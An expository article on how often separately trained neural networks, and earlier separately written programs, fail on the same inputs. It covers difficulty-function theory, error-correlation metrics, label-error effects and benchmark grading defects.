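# Measured error correlation among neural networks with different seeds, architectures and training data

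## Redundant channels and why separately built systems fail together

Redundancy means giving the same task to several components so that if one fails, another can still do it. Engineers call each of these components a channel. An aircraft has more than one instrument for measuring its speed, and a nuclear plant has more than one system that can shut down the reactor. Designers of machines that rely on neural networks, for example to spot pedestrians in a camera image, often run two or more networks side by side for the same reason.

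The value of a second channel depends on the joint failure rate, the share of inputs on which both channels are wrong. Testing each channel alone cannot reveal this rate. Two channels are statistically independent when their joint failure rate equals the product of their separate failure rates. If each channel fails on one input in 10,000 and they are independent, both fail together on one input in 100 million. If the second channel instead fails on exactly the same inputs as the first, both fail together on one input in 10,000, and the second channel adds no protection. The separate failure rates are the same in both cases, and are also compatible with any joint failure rate in between.

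Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is attractive because testing the whole system directly takes so many trials. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, testers must see a system handle about 46,000 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that it fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. Testers completed such a run for the computerised protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain. By the same arithmetic, a limit of one failure in 100 million demands would require about 460 million demands without a failure. Testing two channels on 46,000 demands each and multiplying the results would take far fewer, but the multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently, which also has to be shown. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,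 argued that for extremely low failure rates no experiment can establish independence between separately written programs, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

### What a network learns from, and what counts as a failure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest case, it learns from labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the names of what they show. During training, a program goes through the examples repeatedly and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the network's answers closer to the labels. Any rule the network learns for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post comes from the examples and the way the training went, rather than from a person writing it down.

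Two networks built for the same task can differ in their seed, architecture, training method and training data. The smallest difference is the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing only the seed produces different final weights and usually a somewhat different set of mistakes. The architecture is the layout of the network's layers and connections. A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture, so its first layers combine only neighbouring pixels, while a vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and can relate distant patches from the first layer on. The training method covers everything about how a network is trained except its architecture and data, above all the objective it optimises. One network might have to name the object in a photograph, and another to match the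 photograph with its caption.

Many networks also go through pretraining, a large-scale first stage of training. Developers then adapt the pretrained network to the task or use it as it is. Two channels that start from the same pretrained network share much of their training history, even if different teams finished them.

Researchers measure how often a network fails by running it on a labelled test set, a collection of inputs that they kept out of training and for which they have the right answers. The failure rate is the share of test inputs for which the network's answer differs from the label. If one network takes a cyclist for a tree and another takes the same cyclist for a letterbox, both have failed, and the input counts towards their joint failure rate. Comparing the two outputs would still reveal that something was wrong, which matters for how engineers combine channels. There are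 several competing ways of turning shared failures into a single score. A network's failure rate depends on its inputs. The same network may do well on sunny roads and badly in fog, so test results apply to a channel in use only as far as the mix of test inputs resembles the mix the channel will meet.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers debated this problem long before it came up for neural networks. In the 1970s and 1980s they looked for a defence against design faults, which identical copies cannot provide because every copy has the same fault. They proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification without communicating, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310. Expectations were so high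 that someone suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers, on the grounds that voting would make up for their quality.

All of this assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption on a scale large enough for a statistical conclusion. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. The task came from an aerospace company. The program had to use simulated radar reflections and a set of parameters to evaluate fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass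 its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a single shared set would not filter out faults the programs had in common.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared every result with that of a reference program that had already passed several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference program's.

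Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. Knight and Leveson did not report how many joint failures to expect if the programs failed independently, but their failure rates for the separate programs imply about 127, roughly a tenth of the observed count. Their test statistic, the distance between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations, was 100.51. Anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

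The aggregate figure doesn't show how strongly some pairs' failures overlapped. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million tests, and one Irvine program, which had 936 failures in all, also failed on every one of those 323 inputs. If their failures had been independent, they would have coincided on about 0.3 inputs. Getting the second version from another university would not have helped in this case.

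The programs failed together partly because the students had made the same mistakes. By a preliminary count, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. But programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, as the specification required, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases with limited precision. Each of the four programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this fault, yet it caused more than one version to fail at the same time on only eight occasions. Other programmers overlooked that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. One program failed 231 times for that reason and another only 37 times, but all 37 of those inputs were among the 231.

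Knight and Leveson considered several explanations. Some parts of a problem may just be harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes. Or compilers and testing may catch the mistakes peculiar to one person and leave the ones people have in common. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood later modelled a related worry, that debugging improves each version but may also make the versions more alike.

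Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment so heavily that Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complained of inaccurate statements about what they had done. One criticism concerned the use of students. This looks like the weaker objection, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also shared several faults with other programs. The choice of task is a more serious problem. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, pointed out that the launch decision passes through many OR gates, logical steps whose output is true if any one input is true. Such a gate hides a wrongly computed condition unless all the other conditions are false. The same inputs therefore expose mistakes in every version, even when the mistakes are unrelated.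 Bishop thought the task might be something of a worst case, with coincident failures inflated by a factor of ten to a hundred, a range that includes the tenfold excess Knight and Leveson observed. But he also describes a NASA experiment with 20 versions of a program for an inertial measurement unit. Little of this masking was possible there, yet an average set of three versions failed only four times less often than a single version.

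In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the specification from Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment to AI coding agents in 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the entrance test. On a million inputs, two or more of them failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Joint failures had also exceeded the expected number in 1986, by a wider margin. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson had insisted that none of their shared faults came from the specification, so the two experiments differ somewhat on the cause.

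Redundancy reduced failures on average in both cases, even though the versions did not fail independently and multiplying their individual failure probabilities therefore gave the wrong probability of joint failure. Littlewood and colleagues report that sets of three voting programs from the 1986 experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some sets did worse than some single programs. Among the agents' programs, single versions averaged 387 failures and sets of three averaged 131.

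### The difficulty function

Before these results appeared in a journal, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had used probability theory to explain why such results should normally be expected. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, they analyzed the ideal case of separate development, in which the teams don't communicate at all.

Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that a given development process might produce. For a fixed input x, θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x. An input that every program handles has θ = 0, and an input has θ = 1/3 if a third of them fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee call θ the "intensity" of coincident errors, and Littlewood and colleagues call it the difficulty function. If X is an input drawn at random from those the system receives in use, the average failure rate of a single program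 is the mean difficulty, E[θ(X)], or E[θ] for short.

Now draw two programs separately. On the fixed input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and since the draws have no connection, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)². So far everything is as independent as anyone could wish. To get the joint failure rate in use, one has to average over the inputs, and the average of a square is in general larger than the square of the average. The gap between them is by definition the variance:

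P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product an engineer gets by assuming independence. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input, so that no input is harder than any other. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications, and it is hard to think of a perception task where it would be true.

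Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.1. The mean failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, about one input in 92. If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be 0.0109² ≈ 0.00012. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0010, about 8 times as high.

When the first channel fails, that is evidence that the input is hard. Only one input in ten is hard, but 92% of the inputs on which the first channel fails are hard (0.01 out of 0.0109). The second channel is therefore very probably receiving a hard input too, which raises its chance of failing from about 1% to about 9%. This happens even though nothing passed between the channels and neither team copied from the other.

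Adding channels helps less than independence predicts, for the same reason. The rate at which three channels all fail is E[θ³], here about 0.0001, while independence would predict 0.0000013. Once two channels have failed, the input is almost certainly a hard one, and a third channel drawn from the same process still fails on a tenth of those. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a majority-voting example with hypothetical but fairly mild difficulties. In their example, 99% of the inputs cause no program to fail, and even the worst inputs cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. The voting system would still need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula.

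Eckhardt and Lee stress that whether programs fail independently depends on how much the difficulty θ varies across inputs, not on whether it is high or low. At one extreme, θ is constant and the product rule holds. At the other, on each input either all programs fail or none do, so θ is always 0 or 1. Then θ² = θ, the joint failure rate equals the single failure rate, and the second channel is useless. The error masking that Bishop found in the launch task also makes θ vary, because it hides mistakes on some inputs and exposes them on others.

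The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that the process might produce. A particular pair may do better or worse, and two programs may even fail on entirely separate sets of inputs and so never fail together. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the pair going into service still has to be measured, even when there is a general result about diversity.

### Two different development processes

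Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. Suppose that one team has to work by process A and the other by process B, with a different programming language, perhaps, or different methods of testing. Each process has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. On a fixed input the two failures are still independent, with joint probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over the inputs gives

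P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, zero if the two difficulties are unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than independent channels would.

To extend the earlier example to this case, suppose that each process has a hard tenth of the inputs, with the same two values of θ as before, and that the overlap between the two hard tenths varies. Each process's failure rate stays at 0.0109 whatever the overlap.

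| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00100 | 8.4 times |
| Half | 0.00051 | 4.3 times |
| One tenth | 0.00012 | equal |
| None | 0.00002 | about one sixth |

Moving half of the hard inputs elsewhere about halves the joint failure rate but still leaves it at more than four times the product. The joint rate falls to the product only if an input that is hard for A is no more likely than any other input to be hard for B, which in this example means an overlap of one tenth.

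It is doubtful that anyone gets a negative covariance in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from two sets of experimental data. The Knight and Leveson data gave a positive value. The negative value came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Bishop does describe a real mechanism, found while measuring how pairs of faults interacted in programs for a reactor protection system. When one program got a certain yes-or-no value wrong, it always produced a 1, and when the other got it wrong, it always produced a 0, so they could not both be wrong on the same input. But this concerned particular faults, and other pairs of faults in the same programs had strong positive dependence.

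Using different processes can reduce joint failures even when the covariance is positive. Littlewood and colleagues argue that if two processes are equally good, a pair of channels from different processes should on average fail together less often than a pair from the same process, because two difficulty functions will hardly ever agree exactly. But if process B is very different from A and produces much worse channels, a mixed pair can fail together more often than two channels from A. B's failures may fall mostly on other inputs and still be frequent enough on A's hard inputs to cause this. The theory is even less favorable to mixing processes when three channels vote, and Littlewood and colleagues mention cases where mixing makes the vote worse.

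### From programs to networks

This theory fits neural networks better than the software it was devised for. The development process corresponds to the combination of architecture, training method and data, and drawing a program at random corresponds to training with a new seed. No project manager could guarantee that programs written by different human teams would fail independently on a fixed input, but networks from two training runs with separately chosen seeds do so by construction, once the rest of the process is fixed.

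Littlewood and colleagues also doubted that anyone could estimate θ(x) for real software, because that would take a large number of separately written versions of the same program. But a researcher can train a hundred moderately sized neural networks in anywhere from a night to a few weeks, then count how many misclassify each test image. Large-scale pretraining costs too much to repeat a hundred times, so studies of its effect are limited to the few finished networks that exist.

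The Eckhardt and Lee formula applies directly to two channels that differ only in their seed. On average over pairs, they cannot do better than independent channels, and they do worse the more difficulty varies between inputs. To do better, a designer has to change the process so that different inputs become difficult, and some changes may not achieve this. If a pedestrian is hard to recognise because a parked van hides most of her, the difficulty probably lies in the image, and any network will have trouble with it. If she is hard to recognise because she uses a wheelchair and the training data contain hardly anybody who does, a network with another architecture learns from the same gap, and only other data would close it. If a particular architecture recognises small objects poorly, a different one may be enough. The theory does not determine which changes to architecture, training method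 or data alter the difficulty function, or by how much, so these effects have to be measured.

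## How shared errors are counted, and what distorts the count

When two networks, A and B, classify the same labelled test set, each image falls into one of four groups: both networks right, only A wrong, only B wrong, or both wrong. Every measure of their shared failure is calculated from the number of images in these groups. For example, if the test set has 1,000 images and each network misclassifies 100, with 55 misclassified by both, then A alone is wrong on 45, B alone on 45, and both are right on the remaining 855.

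Both networks fail on 55 of the 1,000 images, a joint failure rate of 5.5%. If their errors were independent, the rate would be 10% × 10% = 1%, or 10 images. The error inconsistency, the share of images on which exactly one network is right, is 90 in 1,000, or 9%. A second network can help on those 90 images if the system has some way to tell which network is right.

Published studies more often give a score that is 0 for independent networks and 1 for networks that fail on exactly the same images. One such score is the error correlation ρ. Give each network a 1 for every image it gets wrong and a 0 for every image it gets right, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists. If the networks have failure rates a and b and joint failure rate j, then

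ρ = (j − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The numerator is the joint failure rate minus the product of the separate failure rates. In the example, the numerator is 0.055 − 0.01 = 0.045 and the denominator is 0.09, so ρ = 0.5.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced another score, error consistency, to find out whether networks and people find the same pictures hard. It starts from agreement, meaning the share of images on which the two are either both right or both wrong, and discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

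κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two networks in the example agree in this sense on 855 + 55 = 910 images, or 91%. Two independent networks with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. This gives κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, the same as ρ. In terms of failure rates, κ = 2(j − ab) / (a + b − 2ab). When the two networks have equal failure rates (a = b), κ and ρ are equal, because both formulas reduce to (j − a²) / (a − a²).

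*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a simple interpretation of κ for networks of equal accuracy. If B copies A's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and fails at random at its usual rate on the rest, κ is the share it copies. With κ = 0.5, B copies 50 of A's 100 failures and fails by chance on a tenth of the other 50, which gives the 55 joint failures in the example.

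Geirhos and colleagues left Pearson correlation out of their analysis because they considered it an unsuitable measure of agreement. The choice of score hardly matters for redundant channels, because an engineer needs j and can calculate it from either score if the separate failure rates are known. Neither score is much use without those rates. In the earlier example with a hard tenth of the inputs, each channel failed on 1.09% of inputs and the two failed together 8.4 times as often as independent channels would, yet the error correlation ρ was only 0.08. Here ρ is 0.5, but joint failures are only 5.5 times as frequent as under independence. Networks that rarely fail can therefore have a large excess of joint failures even when their error correlation looks negligible.

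None of these measures depends on which wrong answers the networks gave. Suppose that on 40 of the 55 shared failures both networks give the same wrong answer. Comparing their outputs would then catch only the other 15. If the task has only two possible answers, such as pedestrian or no pedestrian, two wrong answers are always the same, so comparison catches none of the shared failures. With a thousand categories, two networks that picked their wrong answers at random would almost never pick the same one, so frequent matches suggest that the networks confuse the same categories. Klein and colleagues describe a variant of κ, which Goel and others proposed for language models, that compares the answers themselves and not just whether they are right.

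### Networks of unequal accuracy

Now suppose B misses only 20 images, while A misses those 20 and 80 more. Whenever B fails, A fails too, so A is useless as a backup for B. Yet both scores are lower than for the first pair.

| | Equal accuracy | B much better |
|---|---|---|
| Images A misses | 100 | 100 |
| Images B misses | 100 | 20 |
| Images both miss | 55 | 20 |
| Joint misses expected under independence | 10 | 2 |
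| Error inconsistency | 9% | 8% |
| ρ | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| κ | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Share of B's misses that A gets right | 45% | 0% |

For two networks with failure rates of 10% and 2%, ρ can be at most 0.43 and κ at most 0.31. Either score can reach 1 only if the networks fail on exactly the same images, which requires equal failure rates. Unequal rates lower κ more than ρ, because κ's denominator is the arithmetic mean of a(1 − b) and b(1 − a), while ρ's is their geometric mean, which is smaller. Klein and colleagues point out that if one network is perfect, κ is 0 however badly the other does. If both are perfect, κ is undefined.

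This seriously complicates comparisons between ways of making networks differ. A new training method often changes a network's accuracy as well as its mistakes, and κ with the old network can then fall because of the change in accuracy alone. Klein and colleagues advise comparing networks of similar accuracy. They also mention an earlier proposal to rescale κ between the lowest and highest values that the two accuracies allow, which would give the second pair in the table the maximum score. For a backup channel, the last row of the table is easier to interpret than any of these scores.

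κ can be only slightly negative even when two networks share no errors, because two mostly accurate networks can't avoid agreeing most of the time. Two networks that each fail on 10% of images, and never on the same one, have a κ of −0.11, the lowest possible value at that accuracy.

### Three networks or more

A system with three or more channels has another number to worry about, the all-wrong rate, and the figures for pairs do not determine it. Take three networks, each wrong on 10% of images, with each pair jointly wrong on 4%. Every pair then has ρ = κ = 0.33. It may be that each pair shares its failures on a different 4% of the images, so that no image defeats all three. Or it may be the same 4% every time, and then all three fail on all of it. The all-wrong rate can be anything from 0% to 4%, while every pairwise measure stays the same. (Independent networks would have an all-wrong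 rate of 0.1%.)

Which end of that range is better depends on how the system combines the outputs. If a car brakes whenever any of three detectors reports a pedestrian, it misses a pedestrian only when all three do, so an all-wrong rate of zero is best. Under majority voting, a higher all-wrong rate is better, because at least two of the three networks are wrong on 12% of images minus twice the all-wrong rate. The majority is therefore wrong on 4% of images if the all-wrong rate is 4%, and on 12% if it is zero, which is more than the error rate of any single network.

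Chen (2026), in *When every model is wrong at once, no ensemble can win*, makes a similar point about language models, which people combine by voting or with a router, a program that selects which model answers each question. Any such method returns one model's answer, so its accuracy cannot exceed one minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen therefore recommends grading all the models on the same held-out questions and counting those that every model misses, instead of reporting the average correlation between pairs. This is good advice, but the count is unusually sensitive to grading mistakes, as Chen's own data later showed.

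### Wrong labels look like shared failures

All of these measures treat the labels as correct. If a photograph of a bus is labelled "tram", two networks that recognise the bus will count as sharing an error.

Suppose two networks make errors independently, each on 5% of images, and 2% of the test labels are wrong. On the 98% of images with correct labels, both networks fail with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. On the other 2%, both are counted as failing every time, ignoring the rare cases where a network's mistake matches the wrong label. Each network's measured failure rate is then 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.069, and their joint failure rate is 0.98 × 0.0025 + 0.02 ≈ 0.0225. Putting these into the formula gives ρ ≈ 0.28, even though the networks' true errors are uncorrelated.

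This effect grows as the networks get better. In every row of the table, 2% of labels are wrong and the true correlation is zero.

| True failure rate of each network | True joint failure rate | Measured joint failure rate | Measured ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.0% | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.2% | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.66 |

If some test labels are wrong, two perfect networks would be marked wrong on exactly those items, and their measured error correlation would be 1. As networks improve, a fixed number of bad labels makes up a growing share of their measured errors, which might by itself explain a finding that better networks make more similar mistakes.

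A label error rate of 2% is below the average that Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used trained networks to flag examples where the predictions clashed with the label. They then showed the flagged examples, or a sample of them for the two largest sets, to five paid workers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings.

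The ImageNet figure matters most here because so many comparisons between networks use that dataset, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Of the 50,000 images in its validation set, which researchers use as a test set, 2,916 (5.83%) had wrong labels. The workers agreed on a different single label for about half of these. On another 597 images, they saw both the given label and the one the network suggested, so the given label was one of several right answers. The true number of wrong labels is probably higher, since the workers only saw images that the algorithm had flagged.

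Wrong labels can also hide shared failures. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks tend to reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones do, presumably because they learned them from similar errors in the training data. If two networks have both learned to call a certain kind of bus a tram, both will be counted as right on a bus mislabelled as a tram, although both are wrong. Correcting the labels can therefore reveal joint failures as well as remove them. The inflation in the table is probably the larger effect for good networks, but it is an upper limit, so one cannot simply subtract it.

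### Seventeen questions that all 67 models missed

Chen tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. In June 2026 Chen reported that all the models had missed the same 17 questions, an all-wrong rate of 5.2%. A later audit traced 16 of these shared misses to grading defects and one to a truncated answer, so the corrected count is 0 of 330. The grading program had compared the models' answers with reference answers, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", written in a form that no response could match.

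A defective answer key can produce the same pattern of errors as a blind spot common to all language models, because a question with an impossible answer defeats every model, however many there are. Before the correction, the 17 questions looked like good evidence of such a blind spot. The all-wrong rate was about 2.5 times what a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, and this excess grew as more models joined the pool. Chen now concludes that such a pattern can show that the failures have a common cause but can't identify it, which requires reading the questions. The errors in the answer key also went well beyond the 17 questions. The best model's score was 83.6% in the June figures and is 98.8% in the corrected ones.

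Chen's other June results changed in the same way. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the number of questions that every model missed fell from 13 of 298 to none. On programming problems, it fell from 5 of 63 to none once the checker accepted every correct output for problems that have several. Chen had also given the models multiple-choice science questions without the options, and reported that 10 of the 79 were missed by every model. Most of those ten made no sense without their options. Among the 54 questions that did make sense, there were none that every model missed, although the strictest way of combining the five judges' verdicts would still give four. The only question that every model still missed is one of 124 from a broad exam-style test, and the people who reviewed it thought it ambiguous.

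The corrected count of zero all-wrong answers in 330 questions is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an all-wrong rate of up to about 1.1%. It also covers only cases where all 67 models fail at once, which is far rarer than two or three failing at once, and no car will carry 67 networks. The result doesn't show that any two of these models fail independently.

Other tests have similar defects. The Stanford AI Lab reports that as many as 88 questions, or 5%, in GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school mathematics problems, are flawed by ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys or faulty grading. Fixing them moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest in the ranking to second place. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built an AI agent to search for such problems, arguing that human checkers cannot reliably catch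 the hidden assumptions and brittle grading rules in today's more complicated tests. OpenAI has audited SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, by examining both the tasks and models' failed attempts. The easiest such check for a study of shared errors is to inspect by hand every input that all the networks missed, because these inputs are usually few and defects are concentrated among them.

### Images that every network gets right, or wrong

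Bad labels are not the main reason image networks appear to fail together. In *Trivial or Impossible* (2021), Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained many variants of ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on ImageNet. They usually changed one thing at a time, such as the starting weights, the order of the data, the learning rate or the architecture. The variants had similar accuracy (66% to 71%), so unequal accuracy hardly distorts the comparison. Whatever the researchers changed, κ between the variant and the unmodified network stayed at around 0.7.

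Meding and colleagues found that thirteen networks were all right on 48.2% of the images and all wrong on 14.3%. If the networks had been independent and all images equally hard, all thirteen would have been right on less than 1% of the images and all wrong on practically none. They then repeated the count with eleven networks chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a network trained on images without labels, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. At least ten of the eleven were right on 46.0% of the images ("trivial" images), and at least ten were wrong on 11.5% ("impossible" images).

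Wrong labels explain some of this correlation. If the 5.83% of ImageNet labels that are wrong all counted as errors against both of two otherwise independent networks with the accuracy of these variants, the correlation would be about 0.14, far below 0.7. The paper likewise reports that label errors amplify the pattern but do not cause it. The split into easy, impossible and in-between images explains much more. If the thirteen networks failed purely at random on the in-between images, the easy and impossible images alone would give κ ≈ 0.57. The rest has to come from agreement on the in-between images.

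This is close to the extreme case in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, where either every program fails on a given input or none does, so a second channel is useless. Meding and colleagues confirmed the connection by removing the trivial and impossible images from the test set without changing the networks. The κ values dropped sharply, in many cases towards zero. They conclude that the high agreement comes from the dataset, which hides real differences between the networks.

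This convincingly explains where the shared errors come from, but it isn't a convincing reason to expect two networks in use to fail independently, because a channel on the road can't skip the impossible images. Selecting images by the results of the networks being compared also lowers κ by itself. Suppose three independent networks each fail on half of the images, and we discard the images where all three are right or all three are wrong. On every remaining image, exactly two of the three agree, so any given pair agrees on only a third of them, and κ is −0.33 instead of 0. The paper correctly notes that two networks could still agree on all the in-between images, and the distortion should be much weaker with eleven or thirteen networks than with three. But a κ near zero on images selected this way doesn't show that the networks fail independently.

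It also matters why an image is impossible for the networks. In one experiment, people with no training in machine learning saw an image that the networks always got right next to one they always got wrong, and correctly picked the one that was easier for a network 81% of the time. In another experiment, observers described images whose labels had passed Northcutt's check. The networks' mean accuracy was 64% on images where the observers saw a clear main category and 37% where they saw none. It was 61% for objects presented normally and 34% for objects presented very oddly.

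These two causes have different consequences for a safety argument. An object seen from a strange angle is a real perception problem that a car may well encounter. But if a photograph shows a desk with a lamp, a mouse and a notebook, and the label names only the mouse, a network that answers "notebook" has made no mistake that matters, and the problem is mostly with the scoring rule. ImageNet's shared errors are a mixture of the two, and nobody has worked out the proportions well enough to apply a κ of 0.7 to, say, pedestrian detection, where the question is usually clearer.

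### How precise the scores are

Even with perfect labels, a κ computed from a limited number of images is only an estimate, and authors often publish it without saying how uncertain it is. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, then recompute κ. They do this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

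For the two networks at the start of this section, with κ = 0.5 on 1,000 images, a standard approximation puts this range at roughly 0.41 to 0.59. If each network failed on only 1% of the images and κ were still 0.5, the range would widen to about 0.23 to 0.77. The evidence about shared errors would then come from only about 15 images, those on which at least one network failed.

Klein and colleagues found in simulations that small tests of good networks also tend to underestimate κ. If one network makes no mistakes on the sample, κ is 0 regardless of what the other does. A network with a 1% failure rate makes no mistakes on 100 images 37% of the time. In a safety argument, this bias errs on the unsafe side because it makes the channels look more independent than they are.

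To see how this affects published rankings, Klein and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 comparison of 52 networks with human observers on distorted pictures, where each test condition had only 160 to 640 images. The reanalysis still supported the main result, that people's errors resemble other people's errors more than any network's do. But every network's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, one network ranked first by this measure, and any of the other leading ten could have been second. They conclude that many of the reported differences between networks are not statistically reliable.

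Those rankings concern networks and people, but the same arithmetic applies to two networks. A difference of a few hundredths in κ between two pairs of architectures means little if it comes from a few hundred images. Tests on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images are much more reliable, because the range is about seven times narrower than with 1,000 images.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each network and a test hard enough to lower accuracy to about 75%, or at most 90%. That accuracy target is hard to apply to safety channels, which should fail far less than 10% of the time. Harder images would produce enough failures to measure, but κ would then describe those images rather than the ones the channels will mostly see. Bootstrapping the images treats the two trained networks as fixed, so the resulting range does not include how much κ would change if someone retrained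 both networks with new seeds.

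## The same network trained again from a different random start

Retraining the same network with a new seed is the easiest way to get a second channel and the easiest case to analyse. Eckhardt and Lee's model applies directly, so if the two networks share more errors on average than independence predicts, the excess must come from variation in the difficulty θ. The networks also usually have nearly equal accuracy, so ρ and κ are almost the same, without the distortion that unequal accuracy causes.

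### How much two runs differ

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) set out to explain why averaging the outputs of several such runs works well. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and reached accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They also trained networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Two runs from different random starts ended with weights that had practically nothing in common. They also gave different answers far more often than two snapshots from a single run or slightly altered copies of one finished network did.

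This result is less promising for redundancy than it sounds, because snapshots and altered copies are a low standard of comparison. Fort and colleagues also calculated how often two networks would disagree if their predictions were uncorrelated. For two networks with 90% accuracy and ten classes, their formula gives 18.9%, made up of 18% of images where exactly one network is right and 0.9% where both are wrong with different answers. The real runs disagreed less often than this limit.

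Which random choice the seed changes seems to matter little. Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights had more effect than the order of the data. But in another experiment, changing a single bit of the starting weights was enough to produce the full amount of disagreement between runs. Jordan (2024) later repeated that experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* and confirmed that training is extremely sensitive to its starting conditions in general.

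### Disagreement is about as common as error

Two networks with the same error rate could have a disagreement rate anywhere from zero, if they make identical mistakes, to twice the error rate, if they never fail on the same image. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) noticed that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as each is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this remains roughly true when both networks learn from the same data and differ only in their seed. They tested many variants of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

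Jiang and colleagues wanted to estimate a network's accuracy without labels. For redundant channels, the finding is useful because it limits how independent two runs can be. Let both networks have error rate p, let d be the share of images on which they disagree, and let W be the share on which both are wrong with different answers. Adding the two error rates counts every joint failure twice:

2p = (share on which exactly one is wrong) + 2j

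The networks disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, and also when both are wrong with different answers:

d = (share on which exactly one is wrong) + W

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the joint failure rate:

j = (2p − d + W) / 2

If d = p, this becomes (p + W)/2. W cannot be negative, so the two networks share at least half of their errors. With only two possible answers, W is zero and they share exactly half. Disagreement was usually somewhat rarer than error in these experiments, which raises the minimum. If error is 1.3 times as common as disagreement, the minimum is 62%.

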